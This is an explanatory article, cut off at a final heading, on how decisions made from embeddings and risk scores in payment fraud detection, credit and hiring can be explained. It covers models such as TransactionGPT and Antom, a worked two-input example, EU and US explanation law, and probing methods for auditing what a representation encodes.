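# Explaining Business Decisions Made from Embeddings, Risk Scores and Inferred Intent

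## How a decision is made from a learned representation

Banks, payment networks, employers and online services increasingly make decisions with neural networks that convert the facts of a case into a list of numbers and compute the decision from that list. A *representation* (or latent representation) is the list of numbers that a trained model computes from an input and uses internally. It is called an *embedding* when a company stores it, or passes it between systems, as one vector standing for a customer, a transaction, a text or some other item. The *encoder* is the part of the model that turns an input into an embedding, and the *decision head* is the part that turns the representation into a score or label.

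An algorithm adjusts the encoder a little at a time until its output, a list of numbers, is useful for some task. No step assigns a meaning to any position in the list. This is a problem for the *reviewer*, the person who checks, confirms or overturns a decision that a model has made or proposed. A fraud analyst can form an opinion about an amount or a merchant, but would find it hard to interpret a value of −0.41 in position 112 of 256.

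Many older fraud systems use gradient-boosted trees, large collections of small decision trees that work on quantities people defined in advance, such as average spending over the last 30 days. According to Visa's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026), an explainer aimed at banks, such models commonly give a score and "maybe a reason code" (a short standard statement of a main reason for the decision), while the core output of the newer models is a set of embeddings. Visa also acknowledges that the trees are easier to interpret.

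### One card payment, step by step

When someone buys something online with a card, the payment reaches the network as a record with fields such as amount, time, card, merchant and country. Numerical fields can go in almost unchanged, usually after taking a logarithm to shrink very large values. Categories need a lookup table. In the payment model that Yeh, Saini and colleagues built at Visa (*TREASURE*, 2025), the country code for the United States becomes an integer, which selects a row of learned numbers. Merchant vectors can also include outside knowledge. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Foundation Models in Transaction Understanding with LLM-based Sentence Embeddings*, point out that an index number for "Costco" holds nothing about wholesale or membership. They prompt a language model for the meaning of a merchant's description in one word, and use the numbers in the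 model's last layer as starting values for the merchant's vector.

The encoder then combines the fields, because fraud rarely shows in one field alone. *CARTA* (Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu, 2026) gives the example of a $500 purchase, which is unremarkable by itself but highly suspicious at an atypical merchant, at an odd hour, from a rarely seen device. Its encoder compresses each transaction into 16 numbers and is trained without fraud labels. The training procedure makes two copies of each record and blanks out random parts of each. The encoder learns to place the two copies close together and away from other records, while keeping enough information to rebuild the original. It is then frozen, and a separate classifier learns to detect fraud from the 16 numbers, so the fraud labels used to train the classifier don't affect the embedding.

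The simplest decision head multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a *risk score*, the estimated probability of a bad outcome. The *threshold* is the value at which the score triggers an action.

Ant International, the payments company behind the merchant platform Antom, runs this sequence on live card payments, with timings reported in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). One system assembles the payment's fields and fetches the histories of the user, the card and the device, which takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. A second computes the risk score in about 47 milliseconds on average. A third combines the score with the rules then in force and returns a decision. The whole sequence must finish within 250 milliseconds. The company sets the threshold according to the share of payments in which it is prepared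 to intervene, which is 0.5%. A customer's outcome therefore depends partly on how other customers' payments score, and an explanation of the decision has to cover this as well as the customer's own score.

No person takes part in the decision during that quarter of a second. A reviewer looks at it later, after an alert or a complaint. Help Net Security's *Visa enhances A2A Protect to stop fraud before money leaves the account* (2026) describes a current product for transfers between bank accounts, rather than card payments, that gives a bank's fraud team a unified fraud score and, with each alert, a plain-language explanation of why the system flagged the transaction. That explanation may be accurate or merely plausible, and the analyst cannot tell which from the screen alone.

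The score may also come from more than one source. Visa's detection models typically take at least several months to update, and behaviour shifts faster than that. *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the detector frozen and adds a small adapter, which combines the detector's score with stored records of recent behaviour for the card and for groups of similar merchants, merchant categories and locations. A weekly job can rebuild the records. In deployment, the adapter improved Visa's production business metric by 8.93% to 14.24% across four detectors. With this design, anyone reconstructing a decision needs to know which detector, adapter and snapshot of the records were live at the time. The system logs the versions of its adapters and records.

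### Scores, matches and intent

A risk score is one of three kinds of decision that companies take from representations. Another is the *similarity match*, where a system acts because two embeddings lie close together. Visa promotes this under the name of behavioral linkage: accounts that behave alike end up near each other even if they share no card, device or other entity, which can help investigators find fraud rings. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it has faults of its own. The reviewer of a match has a different question from the reviewer of a score, namely *alike in what respect?*

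The third kind is an *inferred intent*, a model's label for what a person is trying to do, derived from behaviour or text. Han and colleagues come close to this in a case study of where the encoder placed 2,880 already annotated payment histories. Histories of "evasion" (changing cards or timing to get past controls) and of "account nurturing" (building up routine-looking activity before misuse) fell into largely separate regions. In one region dominated by evasion, 95.6% of the annotated retries stayed with the same merchant, at a median interval of 4.8 minutes. The figures for the comparison group outside that region were 70.7% and 22.8 hours.

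The pattern is real, but it is a pattern in timing, and calling it "evasion" makes a claim about purpose. Someone rushing to catch a flight also tries another card within minutes of being declined. The label here came from human annotators studying past cases, not from a system acting on a customer. A system that applied the label to customers would need a justification beyond the one a risk score needs.

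### What Visa and Ant International have built

TREASURE takes the history of one card as input, including five attributes that stay fixed, such as the issuing bank, and sixteen that change with each transaction. A transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, turns these into an embedding, a vector of 256 numbers, at each transaction. One output head uses the embeddings to forecast the next transaction, and another uses them to predict the payment network's signals about the current one, such as approval or decline. Training gives most weight to a flag for abnormal behaviour. Other systems can also use the embeddings, for instance to recommend merchants.

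Yeh and colleagues report a 111% improvement over Visa's deployed system in detecting abnormal behaviour, and an average gain of 104% in recommendation over embeddings trained only for that task. The first figure is a ratio on an in-house metric that Visa does not disclose, so it can't be converted into an amount of fraud caught. Both figures come from offline tests on past transactions, and the team was still working toward full deployment at the time of writing.

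*TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa Research, describes a model that takes a wider range of inputs. It embeds basic data such as time and amount, entities such as the merchant, and about 400 further features that people engineered for the detection task. Its heads predict the next transaction and the chance that it is anomalous. The best version performed about 22% better than the production model at an operational threshold. Simpler versions without the engineered features performed 87% to 90.5% worse than the production model, while a plain transformer with the features but no history performed 7.7% better. These comparisons are more useful for explaining decisions than the 22% figure, because they show that much of the detection still depends on named features, although these are mixed several times before they reach the head.

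Ant International's model is the largest of the three, with about 7 billion parameters, and the best tested. It embeds the transaction histories of the user, card and device; the fields and business statistics of the current payment; and a graph of connections between users. Its score goes to the decision system described above, and the model also helps route payments. From 8 June to 14 October 2026, the company randomly assigned payments to this model or one of two older ones. The overall loss rate was 37.88% lower than with the company's boosted trees, and the rate of chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) was 37.74% lower.

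Those figures pool several payment businesses. For card payments on the Antom platform, the chargeback rate was 28.28% lower in the phase when each model was making the decisions, or 26.09% lower after an adjustment for dates. That is still a large effect, and random assignment makes it much better evidence than an offline ratio. In the earlier phase, when no model intervened, the top 0.5% of scores contained 29.79% of the risky transactions, compared with 7.39% for the trees, but still missed about 70%.

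Han and colleagues also removed parts of the model to measure how much each contributed. They compared the versions by average precision, which summarizes how well a model ranks risky payments above safe ones. The full model scored 3.89%, the histories alone scored 2.46%, and the current payment's fields and statistics alone scored 0.81%. A reviewer who sees only the current payment therefore has one of the weaker parts of the evidence.

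Other firms are building similar models. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, surveys those at Nubank, Featurespace (now part of Visa) and the digital bank Revolut, which trained its model on 24 billion events from 26 million users and adapts it to credit scoring as well as fraud. Mastercard is training its own on billions of transactions. At its Payments Forum, Visa (2026) announced a Large Transaction Model meant to catch more fraud while declining fewer honest customers.

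### A payment small enough to work by hand

None of these models can be followed with pencil and paper, so take one with two inputs and two coordinates. The input *a* is the amount, in standard deviations above what the customer usually spends. The input *d* is 1 if the device is new to the account and 0 if it is not. The encoder computes

z₁ = a + d  
z₂ = a × d

and the decision head computes

log-odds of fraud = −3 + z₁ + 2·z₂

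Log-odds express a probability *p* as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Zero means even chances, and each increase of one multiplies the odds by the same factor, while each decrease of one divides them by it. The results for four payments are below.

| Payment | a | d | z₁, z₂ | Log-odds | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount, known device | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
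| Large amount, known device | 2 | 0 | 2, 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Usual amount, new device | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Large amount, new device | 2 | 1 | 3, 2 | 4 | 0.98 |

A threshold of 0.9, for example, stops only the last payment. Alone, the large amount adds 2 to the log-odds and the new device adds 1, but together they add 7. As with the $500 purchase, the extra 4 comes from the combination of inputs, here the product a × d, and belongs to neither input alone. Dividing the score between amount and device therefore requires a rule for sharing it, the best known being Shapley values.

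### Why the coordinates are not reasons

One shortcut is to explain the decision from the vector alone, without going back to the inputs. For the stopped payment, z₁ contributes 3 toward fraud and z₂, with its weight of 2, contributes 4. Because the formulas are known here, z₂ can also be given a sensible name, "large amount *and* new device".

Rotating both the vector and the head's weights by 45 degrees turns the vector (3, 2) into (0.71, 3.54) and the weights (1, 2) into (−0.71, 2.12). The contributions are now −0.5 and 7.5. They still add up to 7, so the log-odds are still 4 and the probability is still 0.98. Every other payment also keeps its score, because the weighted sum depends only on the two vectors' lengths and the angle between them, and rotating them together changes neither. Yet an analyst reading this second version would report that one coordinate accounted for the entire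 score and that the other counted slightly in the customer's favour. Rotating by a different angle can make the contributions 7 and 0.

The two versions are the same model in the sense that they give every payment the same score. Training could have produced either, and the data provide no reason to prefer one. The rotation doesn't change how the score depends on the inputs. A large amount on a new device scores 0.98 in both versions, so an explanation based on *a* and *d* is the same for both.

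The argument applies to any invertible linear change of coordinates, not only rotations. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows that such a change leaves the output the same if the next layer's weights undo it. When Cain tested this on a small trained network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same and the raw outputs moved by at most about 0.000015. The proof requires a next layer that starts with a weighted sum. A decision tree instead splits on one coordinate at a time, so rotating its inputs would change what it can easily compute. The individual coordinates therefore matter to the tree's calculation, though they still have no names.

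A second difficulty is that information is spread across coordinates. In the rotated example, the first coordinate is (a + d − a×d)/√2 and the second is (a + d + a×d)/√2, so both now contain a×d, the informative combination of amount and device. Larger networks often have more features to store than coordinates, so they pack the features into overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then picks up interference from others.

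Chandrahas and colleagues show that the information in a vector can be hard to find. They used a synthetic set of two million card transactions, of which 0.13% were fraudulent, with each transaction represented by a vector of 16 numbers. A weighted sum of those numbers detected fraud very poorly, scoring 0.008 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while boosted trees using the same numbers scored 0.508. The vectors contained the signal, but not in any single coordinate or any single direction that the weighted sum could capture.

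The vector can also encode information that the model was never given directly. The version of *TransactionGPT* that predicts a customer's next restaurant receives no location data, yet its top prediction is in the right city 42% of the time, and at least one of its top ten is in 69% of cases. This is apparently because people tend to eat at restaurants near one another, so the sequence of restaurants indicates where the customer is. Leaving a customer's location out of the inputs therefore does not ensure that it has no influence on a bank's decision.

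## What reviewers and affected people must be told

Four kinds of people may ask for an explanation of a decision made from an embedding. The *affected person* wants to understand why a system turned down their payment, loan or job application, and perhaps to object. The *reviewer* has to confirm or overturn the decision. A *model validator*, a specialist inside a bank, checks whether the model behind it works as intended. A *supervisor*, either a public authority or a court, checks whether the company followed the law. European and American law entitle each of them to different things.

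### The right to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, deals with automated decisions in two places. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that legislation authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) covers information. On request, the company must supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, along with its significance and expected consequences. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article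 22, so anyone relying on the exceptions should check the text in force.)

Both provisions apply only if there is a "decision", and it was long unclear whether a company that only sells a score makes one. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely a person is to meet payment commitments and passes that score to lenders, who accept or refuse the person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, settled the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the judges relied on the German court's account that lenders refuse in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. By the same reasoning, a payment network could be making the decision if a bank nearly always follows its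 fraud score and the effect on the customer is significant enough.

The CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment the operator had acted on. It refused to disclose more, citing trade secrecy. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the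 surrounding twelve months so that CK could check the agency's answer.

The judges held that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, a standard neither side had argued for. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used, and the agency must explain the system even if it is complex. The agency also had to explain any difference between the favourable result it sent her and the unfavourable one that lost her the contract.

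The words "actually applied" matter for embeddings because they amount to a legal requirement for what researchers call *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, not how plausible it sounds. An account of a simpler process that the model does not carry out would fail this requirement, even if the customer found it perfectly clear.

The CJEU also said that, in a case of profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For the payment calculated by hand in the previous section, the explanation would be that a known device would have lowered the estimated probability of fraud from 0.98 to 0.27, below the threshold of 0.9. The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be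 enough for CK.

A company that claims the details are a trade secret must give them to the data protection authority or the court, rather than simply refuse access. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In practice, a company needs a short explanation for the customer and a much more detailed record to support it, and the two must be consistent.

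### Consumer credit since November 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the revised Consumer Credit Directive, gives loan applicants a newer right that is in one respect wider than the GDPR's. It applies from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender can therefore avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer make a real decision, but it still has a duty under the directive.

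Under the directive, the consumer can demand human intervention. Guillem Izquierdo's *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing* lists the specific rights this includes: a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to express one's point of view, and a review of both the assessment and its outcome. The explanation must cover the risks of the automated processing as well as its logic. For a score computed from an embedding of someone's spending, a candid explanation would presumably identify the kinds of customer for whom the score is unreliable.

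The directive reaches well beyond banks. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), it abolishes the old minimum of €200 and raises the upper limit to €100,000, which brings in many interest-free and deferred-payment plans, such as those online shops offer. But a directive binds private lenders only through national legislation, which countries have adopted at different speeds. Ireland's regulations took effect on time. In the Netherlands, the lower house approved its bill on 6 October, and at the end of that month Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026) still described the legislation as in its final stages.

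### The AI Act and its two start dates

The EU's AI Act sets duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, most of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The entry on credit expressly excludes detecting financial fraud, so a model that only stops suspicious card payments will usually fall outside the rules described here.

Article 14 covers what reviewers need and doesn't entitle the customer to anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must deliver it in a form that lets reviewers understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Reviewers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

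Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the company using a high-risk AI system (the deployer) to explain a decision based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it need not be fully automated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must cover the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides this right, so the Consumer Credit Directive will often apply instead in consumer credit. Article 86 applies more clearly to a recruiter who reads an AI ranking, thinks it over and rejects the people near the bottom.

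It is unclear when the right in Article 86 begins. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act with a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so on paper that article has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed. The text therefore supports two readings. Either the right already exists, because Annex III names the systems, or it does not yet apply to any system, because none is legally high-risk yet.

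The Act will cover a high-risk system put into service before the classification rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. There are exceptions, such as the special provisions for public authorities. A lender could therefore keep an existing model outside the Act for years. The lender's engineers and lawyers may well disagree about whether retraining the model's encoder on fresh transactions counts as a significant design change.

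### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid it by adding a token human review between the score and the outcome. The employee who reviews the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. The SCHUFA ruling is consistent with this, because the test there was how strongly the outcome follows the score, regardless of who formally signs it off.

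An analyst who sees only a score of 0.98 and a button marked "confirm" may have the authority to decide, but has no other data to consider. The company will then struggle to argue that a person made the decision, so what it shows its reviewers affects the legal status of its decisions.

Human *intervention* is the reconsideration that a customer can request under Article 22 or the Consumer Credit Directive after the decision has been made. In a payment system like Ant International's, the original decision is still automated even if someone examines it carefully the next morning. It is unclear whether one declined payment affects a person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. In CK's case the judges treated the refusal of a €10-a-month phone contract as falling under the article, without discussing the size of the contract, so small sums do not obviously rule it out. A blocked account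 would meet the threshold much more clearly than a single declined purchase.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American federal law contains no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it has placed demanding explanation requirements on lenders since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them. Under section 1002.9, these must be the principal reasons for the refusal. The section expressly rules out answering that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

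Under the official commentary to the regulation, the stated reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but must disclose the true reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

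This duty is narrower than the European ones, because an American lender does not have to describe the model's logic or say what would have changed the result. Regulation B also excludes most refusals to authorise a transaction at the point of sale, so someone whose card is declined at the till usually has no right to reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, once gave lenders more guidance on AI in two circulars. CFPB (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. CFPB (2023) added that a lender using AI may not pick a reason from the checklist on the bureau's sample forms if it does not accurately reflect why the lender refused credit. For a decision based on spending behaviour, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to identify the specific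 behaviour. This example closely matches decisions based on embeddings of transaction histories.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They only interpreted Regulation B, so withdrawing them did not change the regulation. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the law firm Venable suggests that companies document how their policies fit the underlying law, and it expects state and federal enforcement and private lawsuits to keep shaping what companies must do. Applicants can no longer point to an official example about spending data, but the ban on giving "you did not reach the qualifying score" as a reason is in the regulation itself.

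### Scores that job applicants never see

Regulation B does not cover hiring. *Kistler v. Eightfold*, a proposed class action filed in a California state court in January 2026, concerns whether another law requires companies to disclose an applicant's score. Eightfold sells software that helps employers rank applicants. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiled information about them and scored their likelihood of success in a job from 0 to 5, without telling them or giving them a chance to correct mistakes. They argue that the scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background files, and that California law gives them similar rights. Eightfold disputes this and has said it uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide.

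If the argument succeeds, applicants would gain the Act's rights to be told that a report exists, to see it and to dispute errors in it. None of these would show them how the model weighed the facts, but they may help a person with a wrong employment date on file more than an account of the model would. The plaintiffs cannot rely on the federal regulator for support, because the CFPB withdrew its 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring.

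### What American banks owe their own validators

Validators inside a bank work under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other federal bank regulators on 17 April 2026. It replaces guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

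The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by competent, independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. These experts assess whether the design makes sense, compare the model's outputs with what later happened, and monitor the model in use. Where a validator can't usefully evaluate the theory behind a model, the guidance describes interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical. This applies to a transaction encoder, because no theory predicts what value a given coordinate of its embedding should take.

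The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even though the vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method. A bank that uses a payment network's score should still understand the model's design and performance, monitor its accuracy, and justify any adjustments it makes for its own customers.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but keeps other AI models in scope. The guidance does not define "generative", so it is unclear whether it covers a model like TransactionGPT, which is trained partly to predict the next transaction but which a bank would use to produce a risk score. Producing that score fits the guidance's definition of a model, which turns input data into quantitative estimates. If a language model then writes the plain-language reason displayed beside an alert, that text is generative output and falls outside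 the guidance. A bank could therefore comply fully with SR 26-2 without ever testing the explanation its analysts read, although the footnote leaves the bank responsible for choosing suitable controls for such tools.

### The questions an explanation has to answer

The list below turns the duties above into questions. No statute contains this list, and the legal basis for some of the questions is an inference. For example, no rule discussed here requires a company to record which threshold was in force on a given day, but without that record the company could not describe the procedure it "actually applied".

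| Question | Owed to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did an automated system make this decision or contribute to it, and in what role? | Affected person | GDPR Art. 15(1)(h); AI Act Art. 86 |
| Which of the person's data did it use, and are they correct? | Affected person | GDPR Art. 15(1) |
| What were the main reasons for the outcome? | Affected person | GDPR Art. 15(1)(h); Consumer Credit Directive Art. 18(8); AI Act Art. 86; Regulation B, section 1002.9 |
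| What difference in the data would have changed the outcome? | Affected person | GDPR Art. 15(1)(h), as one possible form of explanation |
| How can the person object and get a human review? | Affected person | GDPR Art. 22(3); Consumer Credit Directive Art. 18(8) |
| What are the system's limits, and how should one read this output? | Reviewer | AI Act Art. 14, from December 2027 for Annex III systems |
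| What in this case would justify overriding it? | Reviewer | AI Act Art. 14; implied by GDPR Art. 22 |
| Does the model work for this purpose, and where does it fail? | Validator | SR 26-2 (not binding) |
| Does the explanation match what the model computed? | Validator and supervisor | Implied by GDPR Art. 15(1)(h) and Regulation B |
| Which model version, data and threshold produced the decision, including anything the company calls secret? | Supervisor or court | GDPR Arts. 15(1)(h) and 58(1)(e) |

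### "Declined because embedding dimension 212 was high"

A lender that gives a rejected applicant this sentence as its reason leaves almost everything in the table unanswered. The applicant can't tell which personal data the lender used, check that data, or work out what to contest, so the sentence fails under the GDPR for the same reason a bare formula does. It also isn't the clear and comprehensible explanation that the Consumer Credit Directive requires. It gives a reviewer no grounds for overriding the score.

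The lender has a better argument under Regulation B, but citing dimension 212 is still much closer to the forbidden reason "you did not reach the qualifying score" than to an acceptable one. In the lender's favor, the dimension is specific and was a factor in the calculation, and the commentary accepts reasons whose relevance the applicant can't see, such as the age of a car. However, a car's age is a fact about the applicant's circumstances, whereas a coordinate is an intermediate result computed from such facts. This is a reading of the text rather than a court's holding on embeddings, but it is hard to see what purpose the ban would serve if lenders could avoid it by quoting a number from one step earlier.

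"Dimension 212 was high" is also a weak statement about the model, because of the rotation problem described earlier. It may accurately report a stored number, yet give a reason that would not appear in an equivalent version of the same model. A validator could still use it as a lead, by finding out which inputs raise the coordinate and whether altering it changes decisions. It is therefore worth recording in an engineer's log, along with the model version.

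For the payment in the worked example, the business could tell the customer, "We stopped this payment because the amount was far above your usual spending and the device was new to your account. Neither alone would have stopped it." Each part of this explanation describes the model accurately and would remain true after any rotation of the embedding space. The customer can also dispute it, for instance by showing that the device was not new.

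### Can a technical explanation meet the legal standard?

That sentence was easy to write because the model has two inputs and its formulas are known. For real models, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether existing methods can produce good enough explanations. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared these methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that current methods do not fully provide those properties, especially correctness and an indication of how far the explanation can be trusted.

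*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided the year after, lends some support to the more hopeful view. If it can be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, a company doesn't need to interpret the embedding. It can change the inputs, rerun the same model and report what happens. Because the report gives the model's actual outputs, it is accurate about the model, provided the company uses the version that made the decision.

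Whether a counterfactual explains "the procedure and principles actually applied" depends on what that phrase means. If it means the internal computation, the sceptics are right that a counterfactual leaves it unexplained. But a counterfactual does describe part of how the outcome depends on the person's data, which is the other possible meaning. The judgment fits this second reading better, since the CJEU rejected both formulas and step-by-step descriptions and asked that people understand which of their data the system used. Even so, one counterfactual says little about the rest of the data. A lender could truthfully report that a slightly higher income would have reversed the decision and omit that a different postcode would also have done so. When a model reads hundreds of past transactions, the company can choose from an enormous number of such statements.

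The difficulty in American law is ranking the reasons, because Regulation B requires the principal ones. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants, such as those who only just passed. This works for a traditional scorecard, which assigns points to each factor separately. In a model that combines its inputs, the points don't exist until someone picks a rule for dividing up the score, called an *attribution*. In the worked payment example, the amount alone adds 2 to the log-odds, the device alone adds 1, and their combination adds another 4, for a total of 7. Splitting the 4 equally gives the amount 4 and the device 3, so the amount ranks first. Counting the amount alone and then adding the device gives the amount 2 and the device 5, so the device ranks first. Both rules account for the full 7. With only two factors, the applicant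 would be told about both, but with 400 features and room for about four reasons, the choice of rule can determine which reasons the applicant is told.

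## Finding out what a representation encodes and whether the decision uses it

A lender that must say which personal data lay behind a refusal can start by listing its model's inputs, but that list may be incomplete. An embedding of someone's spending could reveal their sex or health, much as TransactionGPT learned customers' cities without any location data. A representation *encodes* a property if someone with the vector could recover the property from it. A decision *uses* the property if the outcome would differ without it. Models encode a great deal that their decisions never use, so an auditor who has shown that a property is encoded still has to test whether the decision uses it.

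### Training a probe

The usual tool for finding out what a vector encodes is a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a representation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested the internal states of language models for properties such as grammatical category and sentence length. For a lender that wants to know whether its embeddings encode applicants' sex, the procedure has five steps.

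1. Choose the property and define it exactly.
2. Collect labels for a sample of applicants. If the lender has no record of sex and guesses it from first names, the probe's accuracy will measure agreement with the guesses.
3. Freeze the encoder, so that its weights cannot change, and compute an embedding for each applicant.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the embedding. Logistic regression, which relies on a single weighted sum, is a common choice.
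5. Test the classifier on applicants who were not in the training sample, preferably from a later period.

If one customer has several embeddings and they fall on both sides of the split, the probe can predict the label from the customer's identity. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of embeddings of medical images and faces, therefore kept everything from one patient or person on the same side.

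A probe for gender can also score well by detecting when people applied, for example if most of the women in the sample applied during a spring campaign. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses this problem in research on whether a language model has seen particular texts in training. Where the seen and unseen texts came from different dates, a classifier with no access to the model could tell them apart, because topics and style had changed. The groups being compared therefore need a similar mix of dates in both the training sample and the test. Testing on a later period is still useful, because it shows whether the probe works after behaviour has shifted.

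### What to compare the accuracy with

The minimum comparison for an accuracy score is the *majority-class rate*, the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. An accuracy of 0.85 is well above that rate if the two groups are equal in size, but no better than it if 85% of applicants belong to one group.

A further comparison uses random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

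A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, and the difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. This probe did slightly better on the real task, but it could have learned almost any labelling of those words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point.

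This control works because the same words occur in training and testing. If a lender shuffles the labels among individual applicants and tests on new applicants, a probe has nothing useful to memorise and should score at about the majority rate or below. That still catches some errors, such as the same applicant appearing in both training and test data with the same label, but it won't reveal whether a probe has memorised employers or postcodes. To test for that, the lender can give each postcode one random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to language models' reasoning, where success depended partly on a state's position in the chain of reasoning. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, to see whether the probe has picked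 up anything besides position.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the original control task design because the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, and because the task may look nothing like natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly one can transmit the labels given the representation, which also reflects how much effort the probe needs. In an audit, the control should be built around whatever the probe might exploit in that particular data.

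Another useful reference is an *untrained encoder*, which has the same architecture but random weights. A random network scrambles its inputs without necessarily destroying the information in them, so a probe may recover a property from it quite well. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of each layer's input they could rebuild from its output in nine image-recognition networks, with both trained and random weights. The difference varied by architecture. An auditor therefore can't assume that whatever a probe finds is there because of training.

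Finally, the auditor should train the same classifier on the raw transaction fields. If it predicts sex equally well from them, the encoder has not made that information noticeably easier to extract, and replacing the encoder would probably not remove the problem.

### Why neither a yes nor a no settles much

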